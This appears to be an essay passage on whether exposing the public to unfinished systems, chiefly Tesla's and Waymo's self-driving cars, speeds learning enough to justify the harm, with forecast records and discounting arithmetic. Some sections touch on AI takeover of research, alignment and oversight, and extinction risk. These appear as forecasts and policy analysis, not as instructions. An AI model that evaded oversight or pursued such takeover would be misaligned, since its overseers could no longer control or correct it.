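Tesla has left its customers to supervise Autopilot and its other driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), on a scale no test programme could match. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the federal filings since 2021, about 85% of the reports from all makers of such systems. Lambert accepts that Tesla's customers probably also drive the most miles with assistance switched on, so the share alone doesn't show that Tesla's systems are worse than its rivals'.

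Tesla blacks out the narrative in 99.9% of its crash reports, and almost always the software version too, calling both confidential. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their narratives. Tesla's engineers may be learning a great deal from these crashes, but without the software version, nobody outside the company can check whether an update made them less frequent.

Lambert's outlet, Electrek, has tried to get around this by matching the reports to fatal accidents in the local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes that an investigation identified. "Engaged" means the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, which doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

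Tesla, by contrast, claims in its own safety reports that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In the hostile commentary *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) calls the company's method lax and says that it understates crashes with FSD on. The driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused, so the figure measures the driver and software together. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of impact, a much shorter window than the federal one. Its customers also drive newer cars than the average American and use FSD mostly on highways, which are safer per mile.

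FSD's greater share of highway driving lowers its crash rate, but not by enough to explain a ninefold difference. By October 2026, 42% of FSD miles were off the highway. If city driving is three times as dangerous per mile as highway driving, and the average driver does 70% of their driving in the city, a Tesla owner who drove as well as everyone else on FSD's mix of roads would have a crash rate only 23% lower. The driver's contribution is probably much larger than the highway effect, but nobody has measured it.

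Motorhead's case that FSD is getting worse is no stronger than Tesla's claim. The commentary cites federal filings showing 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and connects the rise with more city driving. But highway crashes rose by 160%, nearly as much as the 186% rise in the city, so a shift into cities can't be the main reason. Either Tesla owners drove far more miles with the systems on, or crashes per mile went up. The filings don't include mileage, so they can't show which happened.

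### Tesla with nobody at the wheel

Tesla's taxi service began with an employee in the front seat as a monitor. Tesla removed the monitors from some cars on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counts 43 crashes in the federal filings since July 2025, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports a separate count of the filings, also more than 40.

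Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles through September, which gives about 12 crashes per million miles. The IIHS study includes 372 driverless Waymo crashes of any severity in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. IIHS excluded crashes in parking lots and other doubtful cases, which lowers Waymo's rate. But Waymo was also reporting under the older rule, which covered more trivial contacts, and that raises its rate. Tesla's cars may well touch things more often than Waymo's, but this is a rough comparison.

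There are too few injuries for even a rough comparison. Motorhead reports two injury crashes with monitors and one without, which sent someone to hospital. That one crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's 0.67, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 2.8.

Eight of Tesla's reported crashes involved the Cybercab, the model it built for driverless service and began offering to riders in Austin around September 2026. Four of those cars had no driver, and the other four had a human supervisor. Loynds describes one Cybercab that touched an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, one that hit a pothole and one that rolled off a kerb at 3 miles per hour. A crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour caused a minor injury that needed hospital care. The fastest collision, at 53 miles per hour in Florida, happened under human supervision, and the filing lists its injuries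 as "unknown".

Tesla also has staff who can drive a stuck car remotely. Motorhead found five crashes with a remote driver in control, three of them after the monitors had gone. Loynds repeats the observation that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after a collision, so this doesn't show how often takeovers go wrong. Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated system "verified engaged", even though a person was driving. They are failures of the service, but counting them as software failures would misjudge the software.

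NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition asking the agency to investigate whether Tesla's taxis speed in active school zones. It gives the fleet size as about 1,000 cars and lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition and has not found a defect.

Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August, then fell to six in September. Without monthly mileage, these counts don't show whether the service is getting safer or more dangerous. Tesla seems satisfied, as it has dropped the 11 p.m. curfew for its taxis in Austin.

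### Whether more public risk bought faster learning

On the record so far, exposing the public to an unfinished system has not been the quick way to a safe one. Waymo tested longest before opening to the public, and it has the best measured safety and by far the most driverless driving. Tesla's customers have been supervising its software for more than ten years, yet its cars began carrying passengers without a monitor more than five years after Waymo's did. Their first 2 million driverless miles are about half of what Waymo was driving each week in early 2026. Cruise, which expanded faster than Waymo in San Francisco, lost its business.

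However, the comparison is badly confounded. Waymo started years earlier than the others. Its cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheaper but harder to make work. Tesla also wants software that works on almost any road, whereas Waymo prepares for one area at a time. If Tesla succeeds, it may spread driverless cars much faster, and the years of customer driving will be easier to justify. Waymo may also have had better engineers, who would have done well under any policy.

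Money is another possible explanation. Alphabet could afford a decade of testing with almost no revenue, and a start-up that needs revenue sooner may not be able to do the same. But General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so a large budget evidently wasn't enough.

The reporting rules also make the comparison harder. Waymo publishes its miles, and the others publish few or none. Jang found that companies fill in the federal field used to identify driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver, where Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Tow-away counts are also a misleading measure of severity, because companies send a truck for any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

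Waymo drove millions of miles on public roads with trained staff and still finds faults in service, so its success does not show that a company can do without public roads. Laboratory work can, however, rule out a bad system before it reaches them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a closed track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and the tests exposed several previously unknown dangerous situations. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

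The record does undermine the strong form of premise 2, that the public has to use a car worse than a human driver so that engineers can improve it. None of the four companies has shown that this works. Waymo's taxis appear to have reduced injuries from early on, which would mean they caused no net harm to the population as a whole that later lessons had to justify. Waymo cites RAND's model on its website as a reason not to wait for perfect cars, but its own service was far safer from early on than the car in RAND's early-release scenario.

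## How forecasts of self-driving cars turned out

In RAND's early-release scenario, Americans could buy self-driving cars in 2020. Many companies were promising something similar when RAND published the scenario, and nearly all missed their dates. Premise 4 depends on when the later gain arrives, because a delay postpones the gain without reducing the early harm. Anyone can now check more than a decade of public forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive.

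### Deciding what counts

At the signing of California's law on self-driving cars in September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said people could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology, which gives a deadline of 2017. In April 2017, Google's offshoot Waymo invited families around Phoenix to ride in its cars with an employee at the wheel, so on a generous reading Brin was on time. If he meant driverless rides, he was three years late, since Waymo opened those to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. If he meant that ordinary people anywhere could ride, the forecast still hasn't come true.

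Scoring a forecast fairly requires defining the event first, preferably before looking up the outcome. The definition has to settle whether somebody still has to watch the road, whether the service must cover the whole country or only one district, and whether a pilot counts. It then makes sense to measure the slip, which is the number of calendar years between the promised date and the event.

Whether Waymo's cars count as driverless depends on the definition, because they can call remote staff for advice. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since, refuses to call such a service driverless in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. Hubbard reports California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which show 161,824 stops with remote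 help, or about one every 200 miles. Brooks may have meant requests that don't make the car stop.

Remote staff cost money, so Brooks has a point about whether the business can be profitable. But for an argument about harm, it seems more useful to call a car driverless if no human can step in to prevent a crash, and Waymo's cars meet that definition.

### Ten promises by companies

In the table, a promise counts as met only when it was met at the full scale promised. A plus sign means the event still hadn't happened by December 2026, so the slip is a minimum.

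| Who, where and when | Promise | Due | Outcome | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, at the California signing, September 2012 | Ordinary people can ride (scored as driverless) | 2017 | Public rides near Phoenix from October 2020 | 3 |
| Nissan, press release, August 2013 | Affordable self-driving in several models | 2020 | Drivers still have to supervise | 6+ |
| Elon Musk, to *Fortune*, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2017 | Owners still have to supervise | 9+ |
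| Ford, press release, August 2016 | High-volume taxi without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford shut down its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 | 5+ |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, essay, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Most rides still have a human driver | 5+ |
| General Motors, investor presentation, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise charged for driverless rides from 2022, but lost its funding in 2024 | 7+ |
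| Waymo, announcement with Jaguar, March 2018 | Enough cars for a million rides a day | 2022 | About 51,000 rides a day in California | 4+ |
| Musk, Tesla's Autonomy Day, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,000 taxis | 6+ |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 taxis in Austin | 2025 | Cut to about 60 within a month | Unclear |
| Waymo, 2025 | Service in five more named cities | 2026 | All five open by September | 0 |

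Excluding the Austin promise, the median slip is at least five years. The exact median is unknown because seven of the nine remaining events haven't happened. The list also isn't a random sample, since people remember some of these promises because they failed. But Brooks collected twenty forecasts by executives, mostly from around 2017, and found much the same. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and in his judgement none had come true.

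Companies delivered small versions of what they had forecast much sooner than the full versions. Google's first driverless rides for the public came three years later than forecast, as did Cruise's first paid driverless rides. Tesla's first taxis without an employee aboard came in January 2026, six years after the date by which Musk had predicted a million of them. Pilot programs save hardly any lives, however. In RAND's model, the large benefits come from self-driving cars that do much of the country's driving.

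The forecasts were furthest off on the share of driving that self-driving cars would do. In 2017 RethinkX, a think tank that did not sell cars, predicted that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles by about 2030. According to Hubbard, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and somewhat more than half of its fleet is there. That suggests Waymo drives about 230 million miles a year nationally, or roughly 0.01% of all American driving. If the cars' share in RAND's early scenario had risen in a straight line, it would have reached 12% by now. New products usually spread slowly at first, so the straight line exaggerates the gap, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

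As time passed, Musk's target dates also stayed about the same distance in the future. In late 2015 he expected full autonomy in two years, and in October 2016 he promised a coast-to-coast demonstration by the end of 2017. In 2019 he expected a million robotaxis "next year", and in July 2020 he was confident of having the basic functions for driving anywhere by December. These forecasts all came from one man who kept making the same mistake, so they shouldn't count as several independent failures of forecasting in general.

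### Driverless service in late 2026

Driverless taxi services have nevertheless grown. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives a total of 14 cities after that launch, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas. By November Waymo was in 15 cities. Herger cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Brooks's scorecard includes an August 2025 estimate of about 1,800 Waymos in total, and by November 2026 the company was recalling almost 4,500.

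Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Two weeks later California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, so the growth isn't smooth.

Some people concluded too early that the sceptics had been right. After Cruise's collapse, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. That was true of Cruise's cars, but Waymo's stayed on the road.

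### The sceptic's predictions

Brooks wrote most of his predictions in the form "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, whereas a company's promise fails if the event comes late or never. He also gave a latest date for only one of his self-driving predictions, that a major city will ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031.

To score Brooks by the same rule as the companies, we can treat each year he gave as a best guess and measure how many years too early or too late it was.

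| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | What happened | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and restrictions | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 | One year either way |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | About 8 years early |
| Taxi service over a wider area in ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | 1 year late |
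| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 cities by November 2026 | Still open |

The third row leaves out part of the prediction, which was that the same cars would also be used with drivers at other times. With that condition included, the prediction hasn't come true.

Brooks did far better than the executives on the first and third predictions, but he was clearly wrong on the second. He concedes that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for eight years later, but he doesn't count the prediction as a plain failure, because humans help the cars remotely and the stops are less flexible than a taxi's. The remote help is part of how the cars work, and a passenger would hardly notice it. The less flexible stops are a reasonable objection, but too minor to excuse an eight-year error.

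The prediction about 50 cities will probably hold. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that to reach 50, Waymo would have to double its five cities that year and then quintuple the new total in 2027, which he thought unlikely. Waymo instead tripled its cities to 15 in 2026, but it would still have to add 35 in 2027.

Brooks was less accurate about Tesla. In the same scorecard he called its taxi service a facade and wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. Three weeks later Tesla removed the monitors from some of its ordinary taxis, and by about September the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was carrying riders in Austin. His forecast may still hold if a few cars in one city don't count as a realistic deployment, but "realistic" is as vague as the executives' "autonomy".

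### Why the dates were wrong

Self-driving cars can perform impressive feats long before they can perform them reliably. In 1995 a van from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself about 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. The first driverless taxi service for the public opened 25 years later.

If a car crosses the country in such a demonstration, driving about 2,800 miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than once every 930 miles or so. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have a crash that people would report to the police about once every 250,000 miles, which is some 270 times as far. If reliability grows as in the earlier example of Duane's model, where a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many miles, a car that failed every 930 miles would need nearly 200 million miles,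 about 70,000 times the length of the demonstration, to close the gap. The real gap may be smaller because not every failure causes a crash, but an engineer who has watched a perfect demonstration could easily misjudge by years how long it will take to close.

Much of the remaining work is in handling rare situations. Brooks describes a lorry making a delivery outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load hanging over the edge of its lift. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked towards it to make it stop. Eventually it turned round, he assumes with remote help. Lorries, hills and long loads are all ordinary, but this combination of them is the kind of case Koopman warns about when he describes the heavy tail. Nobody can predict when the last such case will be solved.

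New problems also appear as a service grows. When San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, but some of them first sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo said the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. A forecaster who had seen a hundred cars cope with a power cut would have had little reason to expect a thousand cars to block junctions in one.

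The companies also had reasons to be optimistic in public. Announcing an early date attracts investors and engineers, and missing it does a company little harm. Tesla had a more direct reason, because it has sold "Full Self-Driving" as an option since 2016. Brooks thinks many buyers paid for it because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis.

Incentives can't fully explain the errors, since RethinkX made one of the boldest forecasts without having a car to sell. They better explain why the errors persisted, because a forecaster who had honestly misjudged the difficulty would presumably have allowed more time after missing two or three dates.

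Mistakes in the forecasts were hard to see because the terms were vague. According to Brooks, "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere without help, and now means a taxi that works in certain cities and can ask for assistance. A company and a critic can therefore disagree about whether self-driving cars have arrived without either being wrong about the facts.

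Waymo's promise of five cities is the only one in the table that came true on time. By then Waymo already had a working service and was expanding it. It seems much easier to forecast how far a working system will spread in the next year than to forecast when a system will first work. The argument from learning usually depends on the second kind of forecast.

### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

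Self-driving cars arrived later than forecast, but recent progress in general AI was faster than most groups expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts of general AI against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Musk's dates for self-driving cars would have needed a much larger correction.

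| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
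| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Olympiad forecast comes from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It), and the other forecasts come from Todd. The researchers' figure is their median estimate. Todd had been more hopeful than the researchers, but gave the same kind of breakthrough only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

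Some AI forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later, so it would be wrong to score the scenario as though they had given even odds of superintelligence by then.

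Experts have erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older set of AI milestones and found that experts had expected six too early and six too late. So although a run of forecasts in 2025 and 2026 underestimated the speed of progress, the next ones may not.

The latest forecasts have moved a great deal within a year. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, expected superintelligent AI to arrive later than he had previously forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April he had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

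The largest change came in November. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

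All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best researchers with no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mowshowitz also warns that people who compare "timelines" often mean different events, such as the first system with a given ability, its first effect on the physical world, or the point after which humans can no longer change course. Forecasters of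 self-driving cars also used the same terms for different events.

### Ability is not safety

These milestones all describe what AI can do. The argument from learning needs a forecast of convergence instead.

A driving system can complete most trips without crashing and still be much less reliable than a human driver. The open-source system that crashed about once every 330 miles in Liu and colleagues' tests would finish about 97% of ten-mile trips without a crash, so it would look nearly perfect on a test that scored completed trips. A human driver in the cities where Waymo operates completes about 99.996% of such trips without a crash that people would report to the police. One of METR's best-known measures of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. That is a sensible measure of ability, but a car that crashed on one trip in five would be unusable.

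This probably explains much of the difference between the two records. Mathematicians can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that a checker accepts, so a system that succeeds only occasionally is still valuable to them. A car has to get nearly every trip right the first time. Forecasters of self-driving cars therefore had to predict when the cars would be reliable, even if many thought they were predicting when the cars would be able to drive. Cars also need factories and a permit for each city, which new models don't, but these requirements would mostly delay the cars' spread and can't easily explain why Tesla owners still have to watch the road.

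Even if capable AI arrives early, it therefore doesn't follow that safer AI will too, as premise 4 requires. An early date for capable AI may even be evidence against an early date for safer AI. Lifland and colleagues, who expect the superhuman researcher so soon, also write that companies are "not on track to align" it, so they want the industry to pause or slow down. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

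A defender could reply that AI systems doing research will also work on safety, so safer systems will arrive sooner than anyone expects too. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Some of that labour could go into finding and fixing faults. But GovAI also expects such an acceleration to make oversight and control more urgent, because developers would have months for work that used to take years. A date for superhuman AI does not show whether safety would gain from the change, which depends on how the labour is divided and whether safety research speeds up as much as other AI research.

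To support the argument, a forecast would have to give a measurable rate of harm, as Waymo's injury figures do. For example, it might predict that by the end of 2028 AI agents will break into other people's systems less than once in every ten million tasks. If the developer published both the incidents and the number of tasks, people could score the forecast as they can Brin's 2012 promise.

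## Weighing harm now against uncertain gains later

Premise 4, that the later gain outweighs the harm, depends partly on when the gain arrives. Forecasts of such dates have a poor record, as with self-driving cars, but developers and regulators have to decide about a release before they know the date. They can at least work out how likely success would have to be for the harm to be worth accepting, and then ask whether anyone has good reason to think it is that likely.

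### The break-even probability

Suppose deployment causes H extra deaths a year for L years while the developer learns. If the learning succeeds, a safer system that saves B lives a year arrives s years sooner than it would have without deployment. If the learning fails, the safer system arrives when it would have anyway. Let p be the probability of success and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later life counts for less than a present one. Premise 4 then holds if

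discounted deaths in years 1 to L < p × discounted lives saved in years L + 1 to L + s

The *break-even probability* is the value of p that makes the two sides equal:

p = (H/B) × [(1 + r)^L − 1] / [1 − (1 + r)^(−s)]

In one hypothetical case, a system causes 100 deaths a year for 10 years, and learning from it allows a safer successor that saves 10,000 lives a year to arrive three years early. At a discount rate of 3%, the harm is 853 deaths and the gain is about 21,050 lives, so the break-even probability is about 4%. If the learning takes 20 years and the successor arrives only one year early, the harm is 1,488 deaths, the gain is 5,375 lives, and the break-even probability is about 28%.

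Deployment should be credited only with the lives saved by getting the system sooner, which in the first case means those saved in years 11 to 13. Crediting it with every life the system would ever save would raise the count from 21,050 to about 248,000 and lower the break-even probability to a third of 1%.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the first example | Break-even probability |
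|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| Discount rate of 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Discount rate of 7% | 5.3% |
| Learning takes 15 years | 6.6% |
| Learning takes 20 years | 9.5% |
| Twice the deaths, or half the lives saved | 8.1% |
| Speed-up of one year | 12% |
| Speed-up of six months | 23% |
| Speed-up of one month | No probability is high enough |

Halving the speed-up raises the threshold about as much as doubling the deaths. People can roughly count deaths, but they can't observe when the safer system would have arrived without the deployment, so an estimate of the speed-up could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or have the wrong sign. This uncertainty makes the speed-up the most important input in practice. The discount rate, which economists argue about most, is the least important over these periods.

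The condition also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond the deaths already counted. If there is a 10% chance that a backlash delays the safer system by three years, the expected loss from the delay is about 1,930 lives, more than twice the harm done by the deployed system. The break-even probability then rises from 4% to 13%.

### Discounting lives

At 3%, a life saved in ten years counts for about three quarters of a life saved now. Economists usually justify such a rate with the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher of the 1920s:

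r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, or impatience. In the second term, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1 and people get 2% richer every year, an extra pound does about 2% less good next year than now.

The British government's guidance, *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026), sets δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, and adds 1% for catastrophic risk, giving a discount rate of 3.5%. For effects on life and health, it drops the growth term and uses 1.5%, because an extra year of life is worth no less to someone who is richer. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommends 3% for everything, including health. But it would also let the money value of health rise over time, with about 2% a year as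 an acceptable default. Together, these rates discount a life by only about 1% a year, so the 3% in the example is rather high for lives.

Philosophers mostly argue about δ. Ramsey himself saw no ethical justification for counting later enjoyment for less just because it comes later. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, took the same view of harm, and later developed the case with the economist Tyler Cowen. At 5%, one death next year outweighs some 280 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit wrote a billion, which takes about 25 years longer.)

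A common defence of discounting is that people can invest an early benefit and have more later. Parfit accepts this argument for money but not for harm that nobody can invest. If a policy will cause genetic deformities, it costs less today to set aside compensation for a child born in twenty years than for one born next year. The lower cost is a reason to worry less about the later child only if somebody will pay the compensation, and even then the deformity itself matters just as much.

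In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen acknowledges that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero, but argues that people may favour their own generation over later ones. Parfit had considered a similar argument from kinship. He thought any such preference should level off after some number of generations and does not justify inflicting grave harm on strangers. These arguments have little bearing on the example, where most of the people on both sides are already alive.

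Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that under standard assumptions, the discount rate a government chooses for future generations also determines how much weight it gives to different age groups today. Under those assumptions, a government that gives more weight to future generations gives less to the elderly.

### Counting doubt twice

People often defend discounting by saying that distant benefits may never happen. Parfit answers that this is a reason to multiply the benefit by its probability, which is separate from discounting it for time. Doubt doesn't grow by a fixed percentage each year, and some predictions are more likely to be true of later dates, such as the prediction that somebody will have built a safe self-driving car.

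The break-even condition already accounts for uncertainty about the gain through p, the probability of success. Anyone who also raises the discount rate because the gain is uncertain counts the same doubt twice, which can reverse the answer. If a company has a 15% chance of giving up in each of the ten learning years, and is otherwise sure to succeed, its probability of success is 0.85^10, or about 20%. The expected gain is 4,140 lives against 853 deaths, so deployment easily meets the condition. A cautious analyst who keeps the 20% but also builds the yearly chance of giving up into the discount rate will discount the gain at 21% instead of 3%. The expected gain then falls to about 600 lives, and deployment no longer meets the condition.

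Accounting for the doubt only through a higher discount rate would also be wrong, because that rate would keep shrinking the gain in years 11 to 13, when everyone knows that the company has succeeded. Applying it to both sides of the condition would also count the 853 deaths as about 400, although nobody doubts that those deaths will happen.

Official discount rates make it easy to count the same risk twice because they already allow for some risks. According to Freeman and Groom, the 1% that the Treasury adds for catastrophic risk covers existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, without specifying how much is for each. An analyst who uses the 3.5% rate and separately estimates the chance that a safer system becomes obsolete can't tell how much of that chance is already in the rate. The review recommends removing obsolescence from the rate and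 including it in the estimate of benefits.

### How far to trust the probability

An official who is uncertain about p can use its average. If the official thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, 10.5% goes into the condition, and the spread around it makes no difference. But the average has to be unbiased, and most estimates of p come from people who want to release the product or have invested in it.

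Competition can bias release decisions even when every firm is honest. If ten firms make independent, unbiased estimates of the benefit of releasing a system, the highest estimate will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high, and the firm that made it is the most likely to release first.

Asking more experts helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten analysts estimate p at 10% on average, and each is typically wrong by 8 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 2.5 points, and p is probably above the 4% threshold. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, perhaps because all ten rely on the same company's data, the average is typically wrong by 6.8 points. A thousand analysts would reduce that only to 6.7 points.

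Errors in the inputs are also correlated. Someone who is too hopeful about whether the learning will work is probably also too hopeful about how long it will take. In the first example, the developer's claimed 30% chance of success seems to be more than seven times the break-even probability. Suppose, though, that each of the developer's five inputs is too favourable by a factor of one and a half, an error that wouldn't look outrageous in any single input. The system actually causes 150 deaths a year for 15 years, its successor saves 6,667 lives a year and arrives two years early, and the chance of success is 20%. The break-even probability is then 22%, so the deployment fails the test.

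### Very large gains and very small probabilities

The arithmetic becomes much less useful when the possible gain is enormous. If success were worth ten billion lives, a one-in-12-million chance of success would justify the 853 deaths in the example. Nobody can distinguish such a chance from one in a billion. The same reasoning works against deployment, because the same chance that it would lead to the loss of ten billion lives doubles the expected harm. The answer then depends on the difference between two probabilities that people can only guess.

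In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimates that if humanity could settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose at least ten trillion potential lives. He still concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Reducing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. By the same calculation, a ten-year speed-up would justify at most a millionth of a percentage point of additional risk.

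This ranking of safety over speed requires a discount rate very close to zero. If delay postpones all later benefits equally and survival is otherwise nearly certain, a pure time preference of 0.5% a year cuts the acceptable delay from 10 million years to about two years, and a rate of 3% cuts it to four months. The choice of discount rate makes little difference over a decade, but here it determines whether safety should take priority over speed.

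*Astronomical Waste* also suggests a better argument for learning than the argument from speed. Deployment might affect whether a safe system ever arrives, as well as when. In the first example, the lives saved from year 14 onwards are worth about 227,000 today, so raising the chance of ever getting the safer system by 0.4 percentage points would offset the harm from deployment. But lowering that chance by the same amount would double the harm, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish so small a change in either direction.

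### Extinction risk against growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but each year also brings some chance that it kills everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if that chance is below 10% divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States that value is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year.

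Jones considers two values of δ, 1% and 2%, and calls both "completely made up". If δ is 1%, the limit is 10, so AI should run until the value of life reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how much people gain from being richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a ceiling, as many economists assume, AI should run for about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5, which is below life's current value of 6, so nobody should switch the AI on under either assumption about wellbeing.

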